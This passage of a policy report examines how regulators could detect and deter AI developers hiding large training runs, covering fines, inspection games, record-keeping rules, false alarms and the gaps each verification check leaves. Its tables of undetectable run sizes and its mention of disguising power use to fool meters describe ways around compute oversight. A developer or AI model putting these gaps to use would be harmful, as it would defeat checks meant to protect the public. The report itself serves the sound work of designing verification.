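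The state laws also don't require developers to report the information a verifier needs. The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois contain names, addresses, owners and contact details, but no list of training runs. A hidden run could still lead to a violation in Illinois, which will require large developers to send regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. If a developer assessed such a risk from an undeclared model and left it out, the summary would be incomplete. But the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would not apply to a 10^25 run.

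Another gap is that the New York and Illinois penalties for missing documents apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. A young company with billions in investment but few sales could train a very large model and still fall below that threshold. In the EU, it could be fined at most €15 million, because 3% of its turnover would be less than that.

The EU's 3% is also a maximum. The Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If the hypothetical developer expected a fine of 0.5% of turnover, or €250 million, the verifier would need a 40% chance of imposing it to deter a breach that gained the developer €100 million, which it would keep even if fined. At the maximum fine, the verifier would need a 7% chance.

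### Enforcement in 2026

The Commission must send a developer its preliminary findings and let it respond before imposing a fine. Its power to fine these developers began only in August 2026, so a case completed by December would have been unusually quick.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over safety failures, not an undeclared training run. The case arose from the July attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law, claims separate from the state's AI transparency act. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI developer had identified.

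California wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct alleged in its lawsuit, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Taking away profits can matter more than a capped fine. In the example, a developer that had to give up a gain of €1 billion as well as pay the fine would be deterred by a 40% risk of detection, compared with 67% for the fine alone. Knowledge is harder to take away than profits. A court could order a company to delete a model, but the researchers would still remember what they had learned from training it.

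The case also shows how hard it can be to get records. In late September the state had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, citing CyberScoop, reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state, and no court has tested the allegations.

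The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so it adds no fine. It provides for outside auditors, who could make detection more likely if companies let them see chip inventories and job records. A company that publicly claimed to follow the accord while hiding a run might face a lawsuit for deception. Part of California's case is that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive.

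### Certain punishment or severe punishment

For a developer that cares only about the average result, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the fine. If the chance *p* is 10% and the fine *F* is €1.5 billion, the expected penalty is €150 million, and doubling either number raises it to €300 million. Becker pointed out that a government could save money by catching very few offenders and punishing them very heavily, because police and courts are expensive and a larger fine costs little more to collect.

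The result changes if offenders like or dislike risk. For people who dislike risk, raising the fine deters more than raising the chance of punishment by the same percentage, and the reverse is true for people who like risk. Becker cited two studies from the 1960s that compared seven serious crimes across American states. Crime was lower where conviction was more likely and where punishment was heavier, but the likelihood of conviction usually had the larger effect.

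This is fairly weak evidence. A state with a lot of crime may convict a smaller share of offenders because its police are overstretched, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody was deterred. A panel of the US National Research Council reviewed the research in 1978 and concluded only that the evidence favoured a deterrent effect more than it favoured the absence of one. A company with lawyers and a finance department may also respond to the threat of punishment differently from robbers and burglars.

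Certainty is still likely to matter more for some developers. A company that thinks it will fail unless it catches up with its rivals may accept a large risk for a chance of success. It has little to fear from a bigger fine if it expects to go bankrupt anyway, but a higher chance of early detection could stop it from benefiting from the run.

Very large penalties can also make punishment less likely. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict if they think the punishment is too harsh. A regulator might likewise hesitate to impose a fine that would close a major employer, and the developer would probably spend far more fighting it.

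### When the inspector can change its plans too

In Becker's condition, the chance of punishment is fixed, but a verifier may inspect less if it thinks a developer is honest, which gives the developer more reason to cheat. Game theorists call this an *inspection game*, in which each side takes the other's strategy into account when choosing its own. They have studied such games since the Cold War, partly to advise on arms control.

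Suppose the developer would gain €100 million by hiding a run, which it would keep, and the fine is €1.5 billion. An inspection costs the verifier €2 million and has a 95% chance of finding a hidden run, and the verifier values finding one at €200 million. All these figures except the fine are invented. Neither side can safely be predictable. If the verifier never inspected, the developer would cheat. If the verifier always inspected, the developer would comply and the inspections would be a waste of money.

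In equilibrium, each side acts often enough to leave the other indifferent between its two choices:

chance of inspection = gain ÷ (detection rate × fine) = 100 ÷ (0.95 × 1,500) ≈ 7%

chance of cheating = cost of inspection ÷ (detection rate × value of finding a run) = 2 ÷ (0.95 × 200) ≈ 1%

The fine doesn't appear in the second formula. Doubling it to €3 billion would lead the verifier to halve its inspection rate to 3.5%, so the rate of cheating would stay at about 1%. Halving the cost of an inspection would halve the rate of cheating. A larger fine would reduce cheating if the verifier kept the money, since each successful inspection would be worth more to it.

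The verifier can do much better by committing in advance. If a law required surprise inspections slightly more often than the 7% rate, the developer would expect to lose by cheating and would have no reason to try. The inspectors would then find nothing year after year, and someone would probably propose cutting their budget, so the law should fix a minimum inspection rate. That minimum should be well above 7%, because the verifier can only guess how much the developer would gain from hiding a run.

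### What fines can and can't do

Fines move money from the developer to the public, so Becker counts their social cost as roughly zero apart from the cost of collection, whereas prison costs money to run. A threat of punishment also needs no new chips, and developers don't have to show their code to anyone until there is a reason to investigate. Governments could introduce larger fines long before many of the technical checks are ready.

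The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which can have more effect than a capped fine. If the hypothetical developer earned €2 billion a year in profit from EU customers, losing that market for a year would cost it more than the maximum fine. This threat is much weaker against a developer that sells little in Europe or trains a model only for its own researchers.

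When a company is fined, its shareholders pay, while the managers who ordered the training run may keep their bonuses. Personal liability addresses this problem. America's Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, and those who wilfully certify false accounts face up to 20 years in prison. A similar rule for training declarations would give managers a personal reason to check them, and could make staff more reluctant to sign a false statement for the company's benefit.

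The main weakness of fines is that a developer may gain more from an undeclared run than the law allows it to be fined. Under the EU's cap, the hypothetical developer would profit even if detection were certain, provided it kept a gain of more than €1.5 billion. A model that gave it a lasting lead over its rivals could be worth far more. Raising the cap helps only up to the amount the company can pay, which may be little if, like DigiNotar, it goes bankrupt.

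Late discovery weakens the threat further. If the developer discounts future money at 10% a year, a fine of €1.5 billion in five years is equivalent to a fine of about €930 million today. If the developer keeps its gain even when punished, the chance of punishment needed to deter a gain of €100 million rises from 7% to 11%, and even certain punishment would no longer deter a gain of €1 billion.

A fine also can't reverse the harm. If a developer hid a dangerous model and someone stole its weights, punishing the developer would not get the copies back. The deterrence condition compares the fine only with the developer's gain, so a developer could find it worthwhile to put everyone else at enormous risk for a small gain. Where one violation could be catastrophic, a verifier needs a high chance of stopping the run while it is under way, even if a much lower chance would make hiding unprofitable.

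Governments are even harder to punish. A treaty body can't collect a fine from a state that refuses to pay. The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China, which have the leading AI industries, can each veto sanctions there. Other members could cut off a violator's supply of chips, which would hurt a country that imports them more than one that makes its own. They could also leave the agreement and resume their own training, which would seriously harm the violator but also end the restraint the agreement was meant to protect.

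Koopmanschap and Barten leave penalties to the institutions that would enforce an agreement, but describe shutting down a whole facility as the last resort. If all the chips are in monitored buildings, the operator can cut the power to each building from one point. This would stop a run in progress, which a fine can't do. A shutdown would still depend on a hostile government's cooperation or on someone being able to force it.

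### How checks and penalties reinforce each other

A penalty reduces how much technical evidence the verifier needs. To have a 95% chance of catching a year-long run of 10^25 FLOP on the hypothetical fleet, the verifier had to inspect 377 random chips. If all it wants is to make hiding a run unprofitable, the number depends on the gain:

| Kept gain | Chance of punishment needed | Chips to inspect |
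|---|---|---|
| €100 million | 7% | 9 |
| €1 billion | 67% | 139 |

These numbers hold only if inspecting a chip used in a run always reveals the run and a €1.5 billion fine always follows. They apply only to known clusters. If the developer were less likely to be caught using an off-book cluster, extra inspections of known chips would add little deterrence.

Better checks help most when a developer that is caught also loses what it gained from the undeclared run. If the only penalty is a fine of €1.5 billion, raising the chance of punishment from 30% to 60% raises the largest gain a developer can be deterred from seeking from €450 million to €900 million. If the developer must also give up the gain, that limit rises from about €640 million to €2.25 billion.

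False accusations work in the opposite direction. If an honest developer has a chance *e* of receiving the same fine by mistake, hiding a run increases its risk only by the difference, so the condition for a kept gain becomes:

(p − e) × F > G

If a violator had a 7% chance of being punished and an honest developer had a 5% chance, the fine would deter only violations that gain the developer less than about €30 million. Heavy fines based on an unreliable classifier could therefore deter very little while badly harming developers that followed the rules.

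### Penalising missing records

A verifier may notice a problem long before it can prove a hidden run took place. Suppose 1,000 of the hypothetical chips have no records for March. They could have supplied 744,000 chip-hours that month, enough for about 10^24 FLOP. To prove an undeclared run, the verifier would have to find out what those chips were doing, perhaps after the developer had deleted the model. If the law requires a record for every chip and every hour, the verifier only has to show that the records are missing.

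Penalizing missing records as well as proven hidden runs can greatly increase the chance of punishment. If the verifier could prove 20% of hidden runs but would find missing records in 80% of cases (both figures are invented), a €1.5 billion fine could deter hidden runs that gain a developer up to €1.2 billion, rather than €300 million, assuming the developer keeps the gain even if punished. But the penalty for missing records has to be about as large as the penalty for a hidden run. Otherwise a developer could delete its logs and accept the smaller fine.

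The EU's law partly follows this principle. Withholding requested documents, giving incomplete answers and refusing access to a model all carry the same 3% maximum penalty as breaking the Act's main rules. However, the documents it requires describe particular models, so they wouldn't account for every chip-hour. Illinois requires developers to keep unredacted audit reports while a model is deployed and for five years afterward, but failing to keep them isn't among the violations that carry its $1 million and $3 million penalties.

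Refusing access could be an offence too. Baker and colleagues note that a state might block a check to stop inspectors finding a violation. They suggest that an agreement could treat the refusal as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal itself a breach of procedure. The second option is easier to apply fairly, because a developer or state may have reasons other than hiding a violation, such as protecting military secrets. The verifier could then impose the agreed penalty without claiming to know what was inside the building.

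The main difficulty is that records can also go missing innocently, when logging systems break down or staff lose files. If the fine were €200 for each chip-hour without a record, a developer that hid a 10^25 FLOP run by deleting its logs would owe about €1.4 billion, but an honest developer that lost records for 1% of its fleet's chip-hours in a year would owe €1.75 billion. A fair rule would charge much less for a gap that the developer reported promptly and that other evidence could explain. For example, if the verifier's power meters showed that the chips were idle during a logging failure, there would be little reason for a heavy fine. If the meters showed that the chips were running at full power, the developer should have to explain what they were doing or pay the full amount.

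For off-book clusters, the equivalent rule would make it an offence to own or operate a large group of unregistered AI chips. An inspector who found 800 of them in a warehouse could then prove a violation from the serial numbers alone, even if the owner had erased every trace of what the chips had trained.

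## Combining the evidence into a stated level of confidence

The verifier has to combine about a dozen checks, each with its own gaps, into a single figure for its chance of catching a hidden run. It needs this figure to work out whether a penalty will deter a developer, and anyone deciding whether to trust the developer's declarations needs it too.

Under Baker and colleagues' weakest-link rule, the overall chance of detecting an undeclared run equals the chance of detecting it where the checks are weakest. Suppose the verifier would detect 90% of undeclared runs on known clusters and 60% of those on off-book clusters. The overall chance is then 60%, not the 75% average, because a developer that knew these figures would use an off-book cluster.

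A developer may not know how likely each way of hiding a training run is to be detected. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of the checks, so that outside experts can look for flaws, and keeping others secret. A developer that misjudged the odds might then choose a method that is more likely to be detected. The verifier shouldn't rely on this when stating its confidence, though, because the secret details could leak.

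### What a clean result is worth

In an example with illustrative figures, 10% of 1,000 developers like the hypothetical one, or 100, have hidden a run above the agreed size, all on off-book clusters. The checks find 60% of hidden runs on such clusters and never raise a false alarm. The verifier catches 60 developers and finds nothing wrong at the other 940, but 40 of those hid a run. The probability that a developer with a clean result hid a run is therefore 40 in 940, or about 4.3%.

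If *p* is the probability of a hidden run before the checks and *d* is the chance of detecting one, the general formula is:

probability after a clean result = p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)

A second check that can find half of all off-book clusters could reduce the probability to 20 in 920, or about 2.2%, but only if it works equally well on the 40 clusters that the verifier has already missed. A whistleblower programme might if the original check was a satellite search, because staff can report a cluster even when its building is disguised. Another search of similar satellite images would probably miss the same 40 clusters and leave the probability at 4.3%. If it could find ten of them, the probability would fall to 3.2%.

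With two independent checks, the verifier would detect 80% of off-book clusters. If more checks raised that to 95%, the developer would switch to known clusters, where the detection rate is 90%. The probability of an undeclared run after a clean result would then be 1.1%.

The result also depends heavily on how suspicious the verifier was to begin with:

| Probability of a hidden run before the checks | After a clean result, with 60% detection | After a clean result, with 80% detection |
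|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 29% | 17% |

Two rival governments could agree on all the evidence and still reach very different conclusions, because they may start with different estimates of how likely compliance is. The verifier should therefore report its chance of detection and let each government apply it to its own starting estimate. Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence in compliance as a level a verifier might consider sufficient, but the verifier in the example had that much confidence before it checked anything.

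Setting a target probability of detection avoids this problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) calculates how many chips inspectors would need to examine to have a 90% chance of detecting a serious violation. If the world had 2.5 billion AI chips and a violation needed 10,000 of them for a year, inspectors would need to examine about 580,000 chips a year. That is roughly four times the paper's estimate of the number of items the IAEA examines in its inventories each year.

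Experts can calculate how many inspections a given level of confidence requires, but choosing that level is a political decision. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* gives the example of the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and the two sides wanted different numbers of inspections. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

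### Where the detection figures come from

For known clusters, the verifier could measure its chance of detecting an undeclared run by asking a trusted team to hide mock training runs. If the verifier found all 29 of 29 mock runs, it could claim a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, because a verifier with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of finding them all. Finding ten out of ten would support a claim of only 74% at the same confidence. A real developer might be better at hiding runs than the test team, so the team needs time, money and inside knowledge.

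Nobody will build dozens of secret data centres as a test, so the verifier has to base its figure for off-book clusters on past smuggling cases, small trials and judgement. Off-book clusters are the weaker route, and the figure for them will probably also be the less certain one.

### How independent the six layers are

Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification. In principle, a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, but many of the technologies don't exist yet or still need serious testing.

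| Layer | Source of evidence | What it shares with other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records from the chips | Chip makers; records of who has the chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Protective cases, cameras and computers for analysis |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signals | The same cases, cameras and computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | The people who know about the run |
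| Interviews | Contradictions between staff accounts | The same people |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Some of the same people |

If each of the six layers independently detected half of all hidden runs, together they would detect 98%. But suppose the three technical layers all missed the same runs as each other, and the three that rely on people or intelligence also had identical misses within their group. If the two groups were still independent of each other, the six layers would detect only 75%, the same as two independent layers.

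On known clusters, the technical layers are partly independent. For example, a developer could use a stolen signing key to forge a chip's records, but this wouldn't affect a power meter. However, the verifier may need to re-run declared jobs on the same type of chip the developer uses. A hidden flaw built in by the chip maker to help the developer could then corrupt both the original records and the re-run. Baker and colleagues suggest also having the developer convert its code to run on hardware the verifier trusts.

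The technical layers are much less independent for off-book clusters, which meters and taps can't monitor. The remaining methods are tracking chips from the factory and making chips and servers that won't work without permission. Both are weak against unknown factories and older chips. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this would make locked chips only partly independent of the other methods. The six layers therefore overlap most for off-book clusters, where the verifier most needs separate evidence.

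A small, loyal team could defeat whistleblower programmes and interviews at once, and would be hard for a foreign agency to recruit from. Intercepted messages are a more independent source of evidence because they don't depend on anyone choosing to talk. Tampering with chips creates more potential witnesses, which also strengthens the technical layers. A hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design would normally require several approvals and leave a paper trail.

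Repeating one check many times can also add less confidence than it seems to. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 training runs, each a day long, using the disguise that worked best against their test of a site's power meter. The test recognised about 27% of five-minute readings. If the readings had been independent, the test would almost certainly have caught every run within a day. Instead, it caught 44% within an hour and 87% within a day, and 25 of the 200 runs would have escaped however long the monitoring continued. The rhythm of those 25 runs was hard to detect all day, so extra readings didn't help.

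Published research can overlap in the same way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes satellite images as "a layer of independent verification" alongside permits and company statements. But the study builds on Epoch AI's data-centre catalogue, and the study's author contributed to that catalogue. A verifier that counted the two as separate confirmations of a site could be counting the same evidence twice.

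### What each check could miss

This table applies to the hypothetical fleet of 100,000 chips, except where a check concerns chips outside that fleet. The sizes come from the examples for each check, so they would change with the quality of the evidence.

| Check | Undeclared run it could miss | What it relies on | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed training logs | Any size | The developer logging every run | Yes |
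| Re-running declared training | Any size, if separate from the declared runs | Access to code, data and checkpoints | In research, mostly on small models |
| Chip count | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, if 1,000 chips are missing | Records from every supplier | Yes, if suppliers cooperate |
| Scheduler records | 1.3 × 10^25, if 1% of chip-hours are unexplained | True job labels, and proof of idle and failed time | Yes, if the operator cooperates |
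| Active chip-hours from power meters | 6 × 10^25, if the MFU estimate is two points too low | Accurate MFU estimates | Meters exist; the estimates are too rough |
| Operations estimated from energy use | 1.9 × 10^26 in a year | Re-running declared work in the same conditions | Tested on one older type of chip |
| Network taps | 10^23 in a year, inside one server | Taps on every connection between servers | No, only designs |
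| Snapshots of chip memory | 10^25 in a year, with 5% probability after 377 inspections | Every chip securely logging its weights | No |
| Satellite search | 10^25 in 90 days, or over 10^26 in a year at a disguised site | Visible cooling equipment | Yes |
| Tracking chips from the factory | About 10^28 in a year, if one owner had a million untracked older chips | Cooperation from chip makers, and a search for older chips | No |
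| Whistleblowers | 10^25, with 82% probability if 20 people know | Each person having a 1% chance of reporting | Partly |
| Compulsory public log | Any size on the developer's own chips | An outsider able to block unlogged runs | Not for training |

Gaps in different parts of the accounts add up, so the verifier can't just pick the smallest number in the table. If the chip count missed 1,000 chips, the scheduler records left 1% of chip-hours unexplained and the MFU estimate was two points too low, the developer could have done nearly 9 × 10^25 FLOP of undeclared training. That is just below 10^26, but it leaves almost no room for further training on an off-book cluster. If the limit is halved to allow for a split run, the verifier could rule out only runs above about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Even that assumes the verifier has confirmed the idle and failed time and tested whether large jobs were what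 the developer called them.

More access can make up for some of the missing technology. Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the approaches they examined needed years of research, but that physical inspections could often take their place. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one proposed scheme, that effort would include installing special-purpose hardware.

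### When an alarm is false

The example so far had no false alarms. Suppose instead that the checks wrongly flag 5% of honest developers. Among the 1,000 developers, the verifier would flag 45 of the 900 honest ones and 60 of the 100 that hid a run, so an alarm would mean a 57% probability of a hidden run. If only ten of the 1,000 had hidden a run, the verifier would flag about 50 honest developers and six that had, and the probability would be 11%. False alarms have much less effect on a clean result. When 100 developers hid a run, they raise the probability of a hidden run after a clean result from 4.3% to only 4.5%.

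Frequent testing makes false alarms more common. Kimpson and colleagues set their day-long test to raise a false alarm on about 0.1% of honest sites. If the verifier restarted the test every day, it would flag about 31% of honest sites at least once a year. Some sites could also trigger it repeatedly, because honest work such as evaluating a model on a large batch of questions may use power in a rhythm similar to that of training.

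For each site, the verifier could keep a list of patterns known to have innocent causes, as physicists searching for gravitational waves list interference from their instruments. But Kimpson and colleagues warn that an operator who knew the list could make its training run match one of the listed patterns.

Different evidence is usually more useful than repeating the test that raised the alarm. If an independent check with the same error rates also flagged the developer, the probability of a hidden run would rise from 57% to 94%. If it found nothing, the probability would fall to 36%. That is still well above the original 10%, so one clean result isn't enough to end the investigation.

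### From questions to a temporary halt

Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear evidence in stages, each more costly or intrusive than the last:

1. **Questions.** The verifier asks the developer to explain the anomaly. A permanent commission of experts from both sides, as in some arms control agreements, could settle many cases at this stage.
2. **A focused investigation.** The verifier inspects more chips, re-runs more jobs or interviews more staff at the site concerned. The IAEA sometimes responds to an unclear result by repeating a plant's whole inventory, which is slow and expensive. The prospect of such an investigation also gives developers a reason to keep good records.
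3. **More intrusive checks.** A secure computer that normally gives only a pass or fail could release more detail. The developer's own staff could examine the declarations next, and the verifier could read the code itself as a last step.
4. **A temporary halt.** In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its known clusters during the investigation.

At $2 per chip-hour, a two-week halt of the hypothetical fleet would waste about $67 million of chip time, not counting lost business. The halt would stop an undeclared run on a known cluster but not on a hidden one, so a verifier that suspected a hidden cluster would need to inspect the site instead.

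Short-notice inspections have a precedent in nuclear arms control. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites the inspections that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear facilities from 2011, which it puts at 18 a year. It adds that finding even one site in a distributed training run could expose the rest. To protect countries from abusive searches, Scher suggests warrants from an international judge whom the host country has agreed to.

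A developer could also hide a large run behind several small anomalies, each with a plausible excuse. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to discourage this. Imposing these penalties would require a higher standard of proof than asking for an explanation, because honest developers will have anomalies too.

### Wording the finding

The IAEA's annual conclusions are a useful model. For some countries, the agency concludes only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It extends the conclusion to *all* nuclear material only after it has also looked for undeclared material and activities under the Additional Protocol. The difference matters because the older system concentrated on declared facilities and missed some major violations, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* notes.

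A verifier of AI training should word its conclusion carefully and state the chance that its checks would have detected an undeclared run. "We found no evidence" means little without that information, because a verifier that barely looked could honestly write the same thing. If the developer blocked an important check, the verifier may have to report that it could reach no conclusion.

The right-hand column of this table reads from top to bottom as a complete finding. The detection figures are the illustrative ones used above.

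| Part | Wording that claims too much | Wording a verifier could sign |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The developer did no undeclared training. | We found no evidence of an undeclared training run above 2 × 10^26 FLOP. |
| Period | The developer complies with the agreement. | This finding covers every run that was active between 1 January and 31 December, including work done before or after those dates. |
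| Scope | The developer's data centres contained no undeclared runs, so none took place. | It covers training by the developer, companies it controls and anyone acting on their behalf, on any chips. |
| Confidence | Six independent layers of evidence prove compliance. | We estimate a 90% chance that we would have detected such a run if at least half of it took place on known clusters, and an 80% chance if more than half took place elsewhere. We tested the 90% figure with mock runs, but the 80% figure is a judgement and could be as low as 60% if our searches for hidden clusters share a weakness. |
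| Exclusions | The developer's records are complete. | We do not exclude smaller runs or undeclared generation of training data. We relied on the developer's descriptions of small jobs, and we had no access to one data centre from 3 to 9 May. |
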